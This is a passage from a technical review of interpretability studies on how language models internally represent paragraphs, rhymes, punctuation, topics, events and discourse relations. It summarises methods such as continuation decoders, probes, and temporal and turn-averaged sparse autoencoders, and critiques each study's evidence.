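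| Real paragraph encoded and decoded by SONAR | 0.94 |

Regeneration means the original model wrote the paragraph again from the prompt and all earlier paragraphs. Regeneration scores below 1 because the model samples its words partly at random. The SONAR row shows the highest score the linear decoder could reach.

Both decoders score much higher than an empty context and close to the baseline that reveals five real tokens. How much five tokens reveal depends on the paragraph. One example in the paper opens with "Understanding your migraine triggers is", which reveals the subject, while another opens with "In conclusion, the concept of", which reveals almost nothing. The comparison also depends on the embedding model. With a different one, the linear decoder scored 0.51 and the five-token baseline 0.44, but the continuation decoder scored only 0.33.

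GPT-4o mini also compared the paragraphs and rated 76% of the linear decoder's as at least in a related field, compared with 43% for the continuation decoder and 4% for an empty context. But the continuation decoder matched details with some supporting facts in 15% of cases, compared with 3% for the linear decoder and 79% for regeneration.

One of the real paragraphs describes a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The linear decoder produced a paragraph about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, while the continuation decoder produced a template with blanks for the year, place and field.

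The scores may overstate how much information the activation contains about the next paragraph specifically. Paragraphs in the same text usually share a subject, so an activation that represented only "this text is about migraines" would let the linear decoder produce something similar to the next paragraph. Comparing against an empty context cannot rule this out, because an empty context contains no information about the text. The similarity between each paragraph and the one before it would be a better baseline.

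### Planning or retrieval?

Two more experiments largely avoid this problem because the subject changes at the break. In one, the prompt asked for 50 words about cleaning a house, followed by 50 words about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. The researchers saved the activations at the break in both cases. They then combined the activations up to some layer *K* from one case with those from the remaining layers of the other, and checked which topic the continuation decoder wrote about.

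Switching the first 25 of 42 layers changed the similarity by less than 0.05. Switching layers 25 to 35 changed it most, by 0.15 to 0.25. The output layer added about 0.1, which Pochinkov and colleagues attribute to its direct influence on the first word. They conclude that the most relevant layers are 60 to 80% of the way through the model. However, the result comes from a single pair of topics, and the count of 42 layers matches Gemma 2 9B, the model in the next experiment, rather than Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28.

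That experiment examined when the second topic appears. Gemma was convenient because its tokenizer separates the full stop from the double newline. For 20 pairs of topics, the researchers applied the continuation decoder to every token within ten positions of the break. Average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the double newline and 0.65 after it. In a text that moved from blockchain to Mayan architecture, similarity to the blockchain paragraph fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25 at the double newline.

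Pochinkov and colleagues interpret this as a plan that forms just in time. But the prompt already names the second topic, so an attention head could copy "monster trucks" from the prompt at the break without the model having planned anything to say about them.

Suppose someone asks a model to write the village notice, with one part about the pool and another about the bakery. Finding "bakery" in the activation before the last paragraph would show that the model had selected the right item from the prompt. This requires some structural information, since the model has to track which parts it has already written. But finding "new owners" or "six" would be better evidence of a plan, because the prompt doesn't contain those details. The main experiment's closest measure of this is the share of paragraphs with matching facts, which was 15%, and even some of those facts could be inferred from the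 title and list of topics.

The low scores before the break don't rule out that the model already has a plan for the next paragraph. The continuation decoder transplants one token at a time, so it could miss a plan spread over several tokens, as the paper acknowledges. Also, even a model with a complete plan for the next paragraph has to finish the current one first, so its immediate continuation would mostly resemble the current paragraph.

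A better test would use prompts that leave the second topic open, such as a request for paragraphs about any two animals, and try to decode the second animal before the break. Researchers could also use the step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer, since the user doesn't specify the steps. Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, treat a double newline in such text as the end of a step. When a larger model supplied only the first token of each step, a smaller model's accuracy rose by an average of 6.2%, so the first token after a break can affect the rest of the reasoning.

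### Does the newline trigger the next topic?

In an appendix, Pochinkov and colleagues tested whether the double newline itself causes information about the next paragraph to appear. They substituted a double newline for tokens up to ten positions before or after the real break, then applied the continuation decoder at the altered position.

When a double newline was inserted five tokens before the real break, similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, far higher than the average of 0.12 before the break in unaltered text. A double newline can therefore bring in information about the next topic before the first paragraph is finished. But a double newline inserted five tokens after the real break gave a similarity of only 0.31. The model may treat the later newline as the end of the second paragraph and move on, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The researchers conclude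 that the newline can sometimes trigger a plan but does not generally do so.

The two sets of scores aren't fully comparable. The similarity at the real break was 0.62 in this experiment and 0.48 in the earlier one, even though replacing a double newline with itself should change nothing.

### Outlines of whole documents

The same team also looked for a plan of the whole text at the newline after the prompt, before Llama 3.2 3B had written anything. A larger Llama model summarised each finished text as an outline of four or five points. The researchers then trained a linear map from the newline activations to the outline's SONAR vector.

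The results were weak. By GPT-4o mini's ratings, 61% of the decoded outlines had at least a minor match in subject, but only 24% had even minimal overlap in details. The prompt usually gives a title and topics, so a match in subject is poor evidence of a plan. One original outline covered the cost of college, types of student loan and the consequences of debt, but the decoded version repeated "Increased Expenditure" more than a dozen times. Another decoded outline replaced the extinct human species *Homo floresiensis* with "small-scale dinosaurs".

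Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that either this small model doesn't plan at the scale of an outline or a linear map can't decode the plan. SONAR could also be the problem, since its designers built it to represent sentences. Encoding and decoding the real outlines with SONAR would show how much of their content it can preserve.

### Candidate rhymes at the end of a line

Rhyming verse is a better test of planning because the text so far usually doesn't contain the word that will end the next line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the newline before the second line, latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing the "rabbit" latent made Haiku end the line with "habit" instead. This is more than copying a topic from the prompt,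 although the first line still supplies the sound to match. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) notes that the Anthropic study found latents for planned words in only about half of its poems.

*What's the plan?* (2026) identified a latent in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night". It also tends to be active on the newline after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme, where a rhyme is still needed, but not on the newline after the second. Both lines end with the same sound, so that sound alone can't explain the difference. This makes the latent a good candidate for encoding structure.

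Steering at the newline after the first line could change the rhyme in Gemma, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama has a similar latent for words that rhyme with "night", but that latent activated about as strongly at the newline as on words with other rhymes.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second line's rhyming word. Probes at the newline performed well, and a comparison with smaller Qwen, Gemma and Llama models suggested that information about the upcoming rhyme emerges with scale. But the first line already narrows the choice. If it ends in "light", a probe that detects the sound and guesses "night" will sometimes be right even if the model has not planned the rhyme.

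A model can also rhyme without choosing a word at the newline. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced this process in a couplet whose lines end in "stayed" and "laid". At the start of the second line, the model had planned little. Later in the line, latents for the approaching end of a line became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. Attention then copied information about the "-ayed" sound to the current position, so in this case the end of the first line served mainly as a place to retrieve the rhyme from.

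*Planning or Improvisation?* reports the most extensive negative result, from tests of small open models on 444 pairs of rhymes and 8,640 generated lines. Interventions at the newline never redirected the rhyme, while the same directions did when applied just before the model wrote the rhyming word. The newline interventions were strong enough to almost completely determine the next token, but their effect had disappeared six words later.

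The tested models are roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Haiku by the paper's estimate, so the results may not conflict. The paper's latents could also miss a more abstract or distributed plan. The studies suggest that some larger models store a rhyme at the newline, while smaller ones often select it only when it is needed.

Verse may be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) found latents dedicated to groups of rhymes but none comparable for types of code or for cooking, so its method couldn't be used to look for plans in those domains. It might be equally hard to apply to ordinary paragraphs.

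### What punctuation stores about earlier text

Punctuation can also hold information about the text before it. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how well they could reconstruct a passage from the activations at one of its tokens. They combined that token's vectors from all layers into a single vector *e*, then trained a copy of the model to reproduce the preceding text from it. The score for token *i* is

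*Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | e)*

where the *w*s are the earlier tokens. A lower score means a better reconstruction.

In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. Determiners don't mark structural boundaries, so this storage isn't specific to boundaries. It may occur more generally at tokens with little meaning of their own. The trained decoder can fill gaps with plausible text, so a good score doesn't mean the activation contains every word.

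Razzhigaev and colleagues then removed punctuation from questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The accuracy of four models fell by only 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. On BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through a long text, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 5.1 points. Removing common function words had a larger effect on both tests.

The researchers take this as evidence that these tokens store context. But deleting a full stop from the input also removes a visible sentence boundary and makes the text unusual. To test whether the tokens store context, researchers would need to keep the text the same and change only the activation at the full stop.

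Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, examined the form of the stored information. Their sentences all followed the pattern "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. A representation of such a sentence has to include who saw whom as well as the words. They modelled the vector at the full stop as

*h = W vec(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b*

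where *fᵢ* represents a word, *rᵢ* represents its role as subject, verb or object, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The operation *vec* writes the resulting grid as one long vector, and *W* and *b* convert it to the model's format.

Ignoring the verb, let "actor" and "chef" be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and use the same two vectors for subject and object. The sentence and its reversal then give these grids:

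| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| the actor will see the chef | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| the chef will see the actor | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The first column always gives the subject, which is (1, 0) for "actor" in the original sentence and (0, 1) for "chef" in the reversed one. Adding the two word vectors would give (1, 1) in both cases.

This formula explained over 60% of the variance in the full-stop vectors of Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 13B and GPT-OSS 20B, and over 90% for models designed to produce sentence embeddings. Probes could also identify the subject, verb and object from the full stop with high accuracy. Because the sentences were so uniform, the experiment doesn't show how a full stop would represent a longer sentence with several clauses.

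The model may not use the stored sentence summary, either. Zhang and McCoy followed each sentence with an incomplete passive version, such as "the student will be seen by the", and patched in activations from a prompt with a different subject. The effective position was the subject itself in early layers and the last token of the prompt in late ones. This suggests that the model can retrieve the subject without using the summary at the full stop.

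Other interventions suggest that reliance on punctuation varies between models. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" One layer at a time, they zeroed the activations at full stops and question marks and, in a separate test, the activations at all other tokens. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of GPT-2's 12 layers and one of DeepSeek's 24. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but not necessary in those three.

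The details make the GPT-2 result less striking. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient. It comes at the end of the example problem, where a model normally produces its answer, so zeroing it would probably do damage whatever it stored. Full stops were necessary only in the first five layers and were not sufficient there. Zeroing is also a severe intervention, since ordinary text doesn't produce activations of zero.

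Swapping activations gives better evidence about full stops. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the full stop's activation after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the answers matched the swapped-in sentence about 20% of the time in most layers but about 60% at layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. In both models, swapping the activations of the sentence's words became much less effective at about the same layer, so information seems to move from the words to the full stop around that layer.

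Swapping the full stop had almost no effect in Gemma. The researchers suggest this could be because Gemma has a longer context window or learned from a larger model. But they fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights while making only small, restricted updates to DeepSeek and Gemma, so the training method could account for some of the difference between GPT-2 and Gemma.

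## Features for whole passages, topics and sections

In the notice about the pool, "Parents should bring" belongs to the pool topic, although none of the three words relates to water. A latent for the topic would have to be active on these words too, and on about 40 tokens in all before the text moves on to the bakery. A section of a report or a scene in a novel can last for thousands of tokens. Standard sparse autoencoders can learn latents that stay active over a whole passage, but their training doesn't favour such latents.

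### Why standard autoencoders favour brief features

A standard autoencoder encodes each token's activation separately, and its loss is a sum over tokens, so shuffling the activations in the training data would not change the loss. Attention carries information about earlier text into each activation, so a latent can still represent a topic. But the loss is no lower if that latent stays active from one token to the next. Under the usual penalty, one latent with an activation of 1 on 40 tokens adds 40*λ* to the loss, the same as 40 different latents that each have an activation of 1 on one token. In a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the *K* largest activations at each token, latents for the current word can also displace a topic latent.

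Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, describe this as a hidden assumption about language. Minimising the loss amounts to finding the most probable latent activations under the prior

*P(f₁, …, f_T) ∝ Π exp(−λ · penalty(f_t))*

where *f_t* is the list of latent activations at token *t* and the product runs over all tokens. A product of this form treats the tokens as independent. All its factors are also the same, so the autoencoder expects as many active latents at token 5 as at token 500.

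Real activations fit neither assumption. In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, Lubana and colleagues found that activations varied in more directions later in a text, and that the activations of the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance at the current one. Some of this would happen by chance, since 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would account for about 22% of evenly spread variance. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the chance level is probably higher, but much of a token's vector still seems to carry over from earlier tokens.

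The directions that standard autoencoders find also carry some of this lasting information. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the projection *p = d · x* of later activations onto a latent's decoder direction. Their score for a delay of *τ* tokens is

*R(τ) = (p_later − p_overall) / (p_active − p_overall)*

where *p_active* is the average projection when the latent is active, *p_later* is the average *τ* tokens afterwards, and *p_overall* is the average over all tokens. If these are 5, 3 and 1, half the signal remains and *R* is 0.5.

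Luo and colleagues compared ordinary documents with sequences of sentences from different documents. The signal faded more slowly in ordinary documents, so it depends on more than the structure of single sentences. Earlier latent activations also helped reconstruct later model activations, but only when both came from the same document. Repeated words might explain part of both results, because a document that mentions a pool once is likely to mention it again.

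### Latents that switch with the topic

Sun and colleagues, who found the position latents in Gemma 2 2B, also found dense latents in its middle layers that stay active over long runs of tokens. A latent that is active on many tokens will have some long runs by chance. If it is active at random on a share *q* of tokens, its average run length is *1/(1 − q)* tokens. Sun and colleagues therefore divided each latent's average run length by this number. For a latent active on 20% of tokens, the average run length expected by chance is 1.25 tokens, so an observed average of five tokens would give a score of 4.

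Like other dense latents, these come in pairs with nearly opposite vectors. Within a pair, the active latent often switches when the main topic or entity changes, but what each latent responds to depends on the text:

| Pair | First latent | Second latent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12: 7541 and 2009, first text | facts about a casino | looking for a buyer |
| Same pair, second text | healthcare | a press conference |
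| Layer 13: 15275 and 11449, first text | children's mental health | mentions of a podcast |
| Same pair, second text | promotions at a restaurant chain | financial measures |

Automatic labels varied in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced specific labels, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, when given five examples of latent 7541 from one text, but vague ones, such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", when the five examples came from different texts. Sun and colleagues call such latents "context-binding" because they seem to attach to whatever ideas are important in the current text.

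A steering experiment tested whether the directions affect what the model writes:

1. Give Gemma a text of at least 400 tokens that ends after a newline.
2. Collect the phrases of five or more tokens on which each latent in a pair was active.
3. Generate a continuation without steering, then one with steering towards each latent. Steering first removes whatever the activation already contains along the pair's directions, then adds the chosen direction at twice the latent's earlier activation in that text.
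4. Ask Gemini whether each continuation is more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.

Of the verdicts that steering changed, the score gives the share that changed as intended. If the direction made no difference, about half the changes would go each way. For the layer 13 pair in the table, 81.5% changed as intended. This is good evidence that the direction influences the subject of the continuation, although the score doesn't measure how often steering changes the verdict.

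Sun and colleagues then repeated the judgement with phrases from other texts. For latents 7541 and 2009, the share of "unclear" verdicts rose from 4% to 71%. Across the 11 pairs they list, that share was 2% to 5% with phrases from the same text and 53% to 80% with phrases from other texts.

They suggest that such a direction could be a register, a place where the model stores whichever topic is current, so it would have no fixed meaning. But they accept that it might instead represent a single abstract property that is hard to name.

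The rise in "unclear" verdicts does little to show which of these explanations is right. It could occur even if the latents had the same abstract meaning in every text, because phrases from another text are usually about another subject. A continuation about a casino, for example, would resemble neither a phrase about healthcare nor one about a press conference. Repeating the comparison on a latent with a known abstract meaning, such as the past tense, would show how large a rise to expect.

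The steering results also fit both explanations. If one latent meant "background" and the other meant "news", steering towards "background" in an article whose background is about casinos would produce more text about casinos. The two examples for latents 7541 and 2009 fit this description, since 7541 tracks a general subject in both and 2009 tracks an event, but two texts are too few to establish a pattern.

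Reversing the order of the topics could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model assigns registers in order of appearance, the latents should swap topics in the reversed text, but if they represent an abstract property, they should stay with the same content. For now, the abstract property is at least as plausible as the register because it doesn't require a new kind of feature.

### Training latents to last

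Researchers can also change the autoencoder so that it looks for lasting features. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve the first 20% of the dictionary for "high-level" latents. The loss has three parts:

*loss = ‖x − x̂_high‖² + ‖x − x̂_all‖² + α · contrast*

The first part asks the high-level latents to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone. The second asks the whole dictionary to do so, which leaves the other 80% to supply whatever detail is missing. The third applies only to the high-level latents. With *z_i,t* for their activations at token *t* of text *i*, its main term is

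*−log [ exp(cos(z_i,t, z_i,t−1)) / Σ_j exp(cos(z_i,t, z_j,t−1)) ]*

where *j* runs over all the texts in a training batch. The term is small when neighbouring tokens in one text have similar high-level latents and tokens in different texts don't. A second term makes the same comparison starting from the earlier token.

In a batch of two texts, if the similarity is 0.9 within a text and 0.1 between texts, the loss term is 0.37. If the high-level latents have the same activations everywhere, all the similarities are 1 and the term rises to 0.69. An autoencoder therefore can't minimise this term with latents that never change.

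Bhalla and colleagues trained these autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They measured smoothness by the largest jump in each latent's activation between neighbouring tokens, relative to how much the model's own activation changed. Lower values are smoother. The results for Gemma were:

| Autoencoder | All latents | High-level | Low-level | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 75% |
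| Matryoshka (same split, no contrast term) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 75% |
| BatchTopK (no split) | 0.13 | – | – | 76% |

The new loss hardly affects reconstruction. The temporal dictionary as a whole is also no smoother than the BatchTopK one, so the loss seems mainly to sort lasting and brief features into separate groups. The 2025 version of *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the high-level latents are the smoother group on other measures too, including one based on Fourier transforms.

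The next probes used questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. They predicted the question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal autoencoders did considerably better than standard ones on subject and question, and about equally well on part of speech. In Pythia, replacing the contrast term with a simple penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens reduced probe accuracy by 0.07 for subject and 0.10 for question. Comparing each token with a random one up to 25 tokens back, instead of its neighbour, improved accuracy by 0.11 for question but reduced it by 0.10 for part of speech.

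The clearest demonstration used texts joined end to end. One sequence contained part of Newton's *Principia* in Latin, a genetics question and an English passage from the Bhagavad Gita. The most active temporal latents changed at the joins, and their automatic labels matched the passages, such as "Worship and spiritual practices" for the Gita. The most active Matryoshka latents fluctuated throughout and had labels such as "Sentence endings or periods".

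These passages differ in language, vocabulary and format, so separating them is much easier than finding where a village notice moves from the pool to the bakery. The training loss also directly rewards similar latents within a text and different ones across texts. Smooth activations with sudden changes at the joins therefore show that the training worked, but not that the language model itself divides a text into segments. An autoencoder trained in the same way on running averages of word vectors might produce a similar pattern, even though running averages don't represent boundaries.

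The probe results are better evidence because the training loss used no subject labels. They show that a small set of latents can capture information about subject matter in the activations. Testing for segmentation would require continuous documents in which people have marked the topic boundaries, and a comparison with a method that uses only the words.

In another joined text, some latents stayed active after the text moved to an unrelated passage. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model retains earlier context. This explanation is supported by the fact that the trained autoencoder still encodes each token separately, so it can't carry anything forward itself.

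The autoencoder that Luo and colleagues propose does carry information forward. Each latent has a state *h*, which combines its previous state with its new activation *a*:

*h_t = λh_(t−1) + (1 − λ)a_t*

Each latent has its own learned *λ*, which is unrelated to the *λ* in the sparsity penalty. If *λ* is 0.99, the state takes 69 tokens to fall by half after the latent stops activating. In the notice, a pool latent with that value would still be at about 90% of its strength after the last words about the bakery. Such a latent could help identify the subject of a long passage but would be a poor guide to where the passage ends.

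The smoothness of these states is again partly built in, but the learned values of *λ* are informative because the loss doesn't reward high values directly. Training should therefore raise *λ* only where carrying a latent forward improves reconstruction. Most latents ended up with short timescales and a few with long ones. A probe on the slowest latents predicted the current subject nearly as well as a probe on latents the researchers had picked using the subject labels.

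### Event boundaries in stories

Lubana and colleagues take another approach, called Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation into two parts:

*x_t ≈ x_predictable + x_novel*

The method splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer builds the predictable part from the activations of earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes the remainder. If the method works as intended, slowly changing information, such as the current scene, should end up in the predictable part, and information about the latest word in the novel part. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as accurately as standard autoencoders, with roughly 80% of the reconstruction's size coming from the predictable part.

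To test for event boundaries, the researchers asked GPT-5 to write 50 short stories with sudden changes of event, most under 150 tokens long. GPT-5 also labelled the events, and the researchers checked that its labels broadly matched their expectations. They then measured the cosine similarity between latent activations at every pair of tokens in a story. In the predictable part, tokens from the same event were much more similar than tokens from different events. In the novel part and the standard autoencoders, similarity was generally low for both kinds of pair.

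Distance between tokens could explain much of this difference. In a 120-token story with four equal events, two tokens from the same event are about 10 tokens apart on average, while two from different events are about 50 apart. The predictable part is a weighted mixture of earlier activations, and neighbouring tokens have almost the same earlier text, so their predictable parts would probably be more similar than those of distant tokens even if the model didn't represent events at all. Comparing pairs that are the same distance apart, such as 10 tokens, with and without an event boundary between them would remove the effect of distance.

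The similarity maps show blocks that seem to line up with the events. This suggests that distance isn't the whole explanation, because distance alone would make similarity fade gradually on either side of each token. Adding noise to the activations merges the blocks into larger ones. When a clustering algorithm grouped the tokens of a story, clusters from the predictable part roughly matched the story's events, while clusters from standard autoencoders mostly grouped similar words. This evidence is suggestive, but it depends on judging a few maps by eye, and the sudden changes in these stories probably come with obvious changes in vocabulary.

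The predictable part also separated the user's text from the assistant's in 1,000 conversations. Speaking turns are a kind of document structure, but chat formats mark them with special tokens, so this result could reflect those tokens. Swapping them would show whether the representation follows the tokens or each participant's writing style.

Most of this evidence is correlational. The only intervention used an artificial task, in which the model had to infer which words were neighbours from a random walk through a grid of nine words. Replacing the predictable part changed the next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine words. Nobody changed the predictable part in a story to see whether the model would start a new event. The method also works best in middle layers. In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the predictable part was no longer the larger one, possibly because late layers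 mostly serve to predict the next token.

### One description for a whole passage

Averaging is a simpler way to find lasting features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) ran Qwen 2.5 7B over existing transcripts of chatbot conversations and trained an autoencoder on the model's mean activation for each turn. If the part of an activation that represents the current word varies independently from token to token, averaging over 100 tokens shrinks it to about a tenth of its usual size, while any part that is the same at every token keeps its full size. The average is therefore useful for finding features of subject and style, but it discards where in the turn anything changed.

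One example was a 351-token outline for a blog post on car safety. The turn-averaged autoencoder had an active latent labelled "Structured outlines with Roman numeral hierarchical sections", and others for advice about cars and for safety regulation. A standard autoencoder's list, made by adding up each latent's activations over the turn, included only a label for bullets, section markers and list items, along with general business vocabulary. Der and colleagues chose their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, so they don't show how typical it is. The outline latent's label also mentions Roman numerals, a surface cue. Rewriting the outline with plain numbers, or indents alone, would show whether the latent represents a hierarchy of sections.

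In the Japanese conference paper *An Analysis of Document Topic Interpretation in Large Language Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (translated title), Kato and Kobayashi (2026) instead grouped standard latents into topics. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, an older method that describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. They replaced the words with the latents active in the first 256 tokens of each of 1,800 news texts about education, science and sport.

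Of the eight topics the method found, two corresponded to sport, two to education and one to science, while the other three were common to news in general. The texts in each category also tended to fall into about two groups. Kato and Kobayashi suggest that the model's topics may be finer than the human categories. However, some splitting is inevitable when the method is set to find eight topics in three categories, and applying it to the words themselves might split the categories similarly. Kato and Kobayashi also removed latents that were active in more than 35% of the texts, which would exclude most dense latents, including any that switch with the topic. The paper was not peer reviewed.

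Autoencoders can also work on text embeddings, the single vectors that separate models produce for whole texts. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports document-level features with better interpretability scores than those from language model activations. These features describe embeddings, but a language model predicting the next token might represent the same document differently.

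### Headings and section hierarchy

A section heading applies to everything beneath it until the next heading of the same or a higher level. To represent this fully, a model would need to encode which text is a heading and how the sections are nested. *Document Structure in Long Document Transformers* (2024) built a set of probes for this information and applied them to LED and LongT5, two long-document models that predate the current generation of language models.

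The probes treat a document as a tree whose nodes are parts such as headings and paragraphs. Both models represented a node's function and its place in the hierarchy, although neither had explicit training on document structure. The researchers saw room for improvement in these representations. Turning a document into one long string of tokens loses some of its structure, so they also added that information back to the input. This made the structure easier to decode and improved results on two tasks: answering questions from scientific papers and drawing conclusions from clinical ones.

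Several probe scores correlated with performance on these tasks, and the paper attributes the improvement to better representations of structure. This is reasonable, but the added information could also have helped the models directly. A heading label in the input makes it easier for a probe to detect a heading and for the model to find a relevant section, even if neither effect causes the other.

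LED and LongT5 also have an advantage over left-to-right models such as Gemma and Qwen. Like MolFormer, they have encoders, so the vector at a heading can contain information about the section below it. In Gemma or Qwen, information about the heading's role may appear later, in the vectors of the section's text.

According to the paper, its probes would work on current language models if researchers had access to the activations. A version for left-to-right models should test several positions, such as the end of the heading, the first sentence below it and the start of the next section. It should also include unformatted headings and bold or numbered lines that aren't headings, because a probe could otherwise succeed by recognising short lines or section numbers.

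### Narrative structure in generated books

Novels contain much longer units than the stories in the event experiments. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, trained a model to turn a short prompt into a plan, and then the plan into a full book. They derived the training plans from about 6,000 public-domain books. Language models divided each chapter into scenes, based on changes of setting, time, character or point of view, and summarised the scenes, then the chapters, then the whole book. In training, the model worked in the reverse order, writing the plan first and the original prose last.

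The paper uses sparse autoencoder features to examine internal representations associated with narrative structure. It also analyzes the model's attention to find out whether the model uses its plan as intended.

The training data include labels that are convenient for selecting such features. The researchers had a language model score every scene from 0 to 100 on seven properties, including action, dialogue, exposition and pacing, and averaged the scores from several attempts. A latent whose activation rises and falls with the exposition score, for example, would be a candidate for representing a scene's role in the story. But scenes with high dialogue scores almost always contain quotation marks, and scenes with high action scores probably contain particular verbs, so a latent could correlate with these scores just by responding to a few common tokens.

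The plan is in the model's context while it writes each chapter, and it already describes what happens in every scene. A latent that marks a story's turning point might therefore reflect information copied from the plan. Changing the plan while keeping the prose the same would show how much the latent depends on the plan. Generating the same chapter with the latent ablated would show whether the model can follow the plan without it.

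## How models represent relations between statements

No word in the village notice marks the failed pump as the reason for the closure, so a model has to combine the meanings of both statements to represent the relation. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers looked for representations of such relations in models that are small and old by current standards. Simple baselines account for a surprising amount of what they found.

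### Rhetorical features of film reviews

In *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2020) tried to predict the rhetorical make-up of a whole document. They described each text with 24 numbers: how often each of 18 relations occurs, the mean and variance of discourse unit length, and four measures of the depth and branching of the text's RST tree. They used an automatic parser to get these numbers for 40,833 film reviews. The labels were noisy because the best parsers of the time scored only slightly above 60%.

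The probe had to turn a review of any length into a fixed set of inputs. With the tokens' vectors as the rows of a matrix *X*, it computed

*A = (XW)ᵀ(XW)*

where the learned matrix *W* shrinks each vector to ten numbers. *A* is then a 10-by-10 grid for every review, and a linear map predicts the 24 features from its entries.

Zhu and colleagues applied the probe to every layer of six models. Google's BERT, a multilingual version of it and the related RoBERTa did best, with little difference between their layers. GPT-2 did worst, and the paper suggests this is because it reads text only from left to right, while those three models read in both directions.

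One baseline replaced the language model with a random vector for each word in the vocabulary. Its average squared error was 0.724, on features rescaled to a variance of 1. GPT-2's layers, when averaged together, did worse than this. Always guessing the average would score 1.0 on the same scale, so random vectors remove more than a quarter of the error. (The paper gives a far larger error for guessing the average, 6,799 on the tree features, but this almost exactly matches the variance of those features before rescaling.)

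The random vectors carry no information about meaning, and *A* is a sum over tokens that does not depend on their order. The baseline can therefore use only which words occur and how often. The sum also grows with the length of the review, and long reviews contain more relations of most kinds, so the probe could predict many of the features from length and a few common words such as "but".

### Seven tasks in four languages

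Koto and colleagues tested seven models on seven tasks. Three of the tasks came from RST: dividing a text into units, deciding which of two units is the nucleus, and naming the relation between them. The other four were choosing the next sentence, putting shuffled sentences in order, supplying a missing connective, and choosing the ending of a story. In each case, they trained a small classifier on the activations of one layer and left the model unchanged.

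BERT reached 99% accuracy at choosing the next sentence from four options. In the paper's example, the passage is about a capsized ship, while the wrong options mention a television channel, an election and a bombing, so recognising the subject is enough to choose correctly. Restoring the order of three to seven sentences from one article was much harder. In English, no model's rank correlation with the true order rose far above 0.4. BERT models for German and Spanish reached up to 0.65 and 0.58, but they sorted sentences from Wikipedia instead of news articles.

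For naming relations, the paper's label counts give a useful baseline, which is the share of the most common relation in each corpus. The table compares it with the accuracy of a separate BERT model for each language:

| Language | Number of relations | Most common relation | BERT, layer 1 | BERT, best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18 | 37% | 38% | 65% (7–9) |
| Chinese | 4 | 57% | 58% | 68% (9–10) |
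| German | 31 | 11% | 16% | 35% (8 and 10) |
| Spanish | 29 | 23% | 29% | 56% (10) |

Chinese has the highest score but the smallest gain over the baseline. In all four languages, accuracy starts close to the baseline and peaks in the upper half of the model, as we would expect if BERT builds up information about relations layer by layer.

However, for BERT the classifier used only the vector of a special token at the start of the input, which has collected little from the text by layer 1. For GPT-2 it averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each unit. With GPT-2 it already scored 55% at layer 1, 18 points above the baseline, when the vectors still largely reflect individual words. It peaked at layer 7 with only 60%, 23 points above the baseline.

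The connective task is more informative because the connectives have been removed from its sentence pairs. Always choosing "and" would be right 21% of the time. BERT reached 59% and GPT-2 52%, so the activations contain other clues to the relation. Some of these clues are grammatical, though. In one example from the paper, the missing word comes between "Two men nudged the door open" and "Slipped into the room with him." The second part has no subject, which suggests "and" regardless of how the two parts are related in meaning.

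### Trees from attention

Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, extracted discourse trees without training a probe. They assumed that units with strong attention between them belong close together in the tree. For each attention head in BERT and in the encoder of BART, a model from Meta, they followed these steps:

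1. Slide a window over the document one token at a time, and average the attention weights wherever windows overlap.
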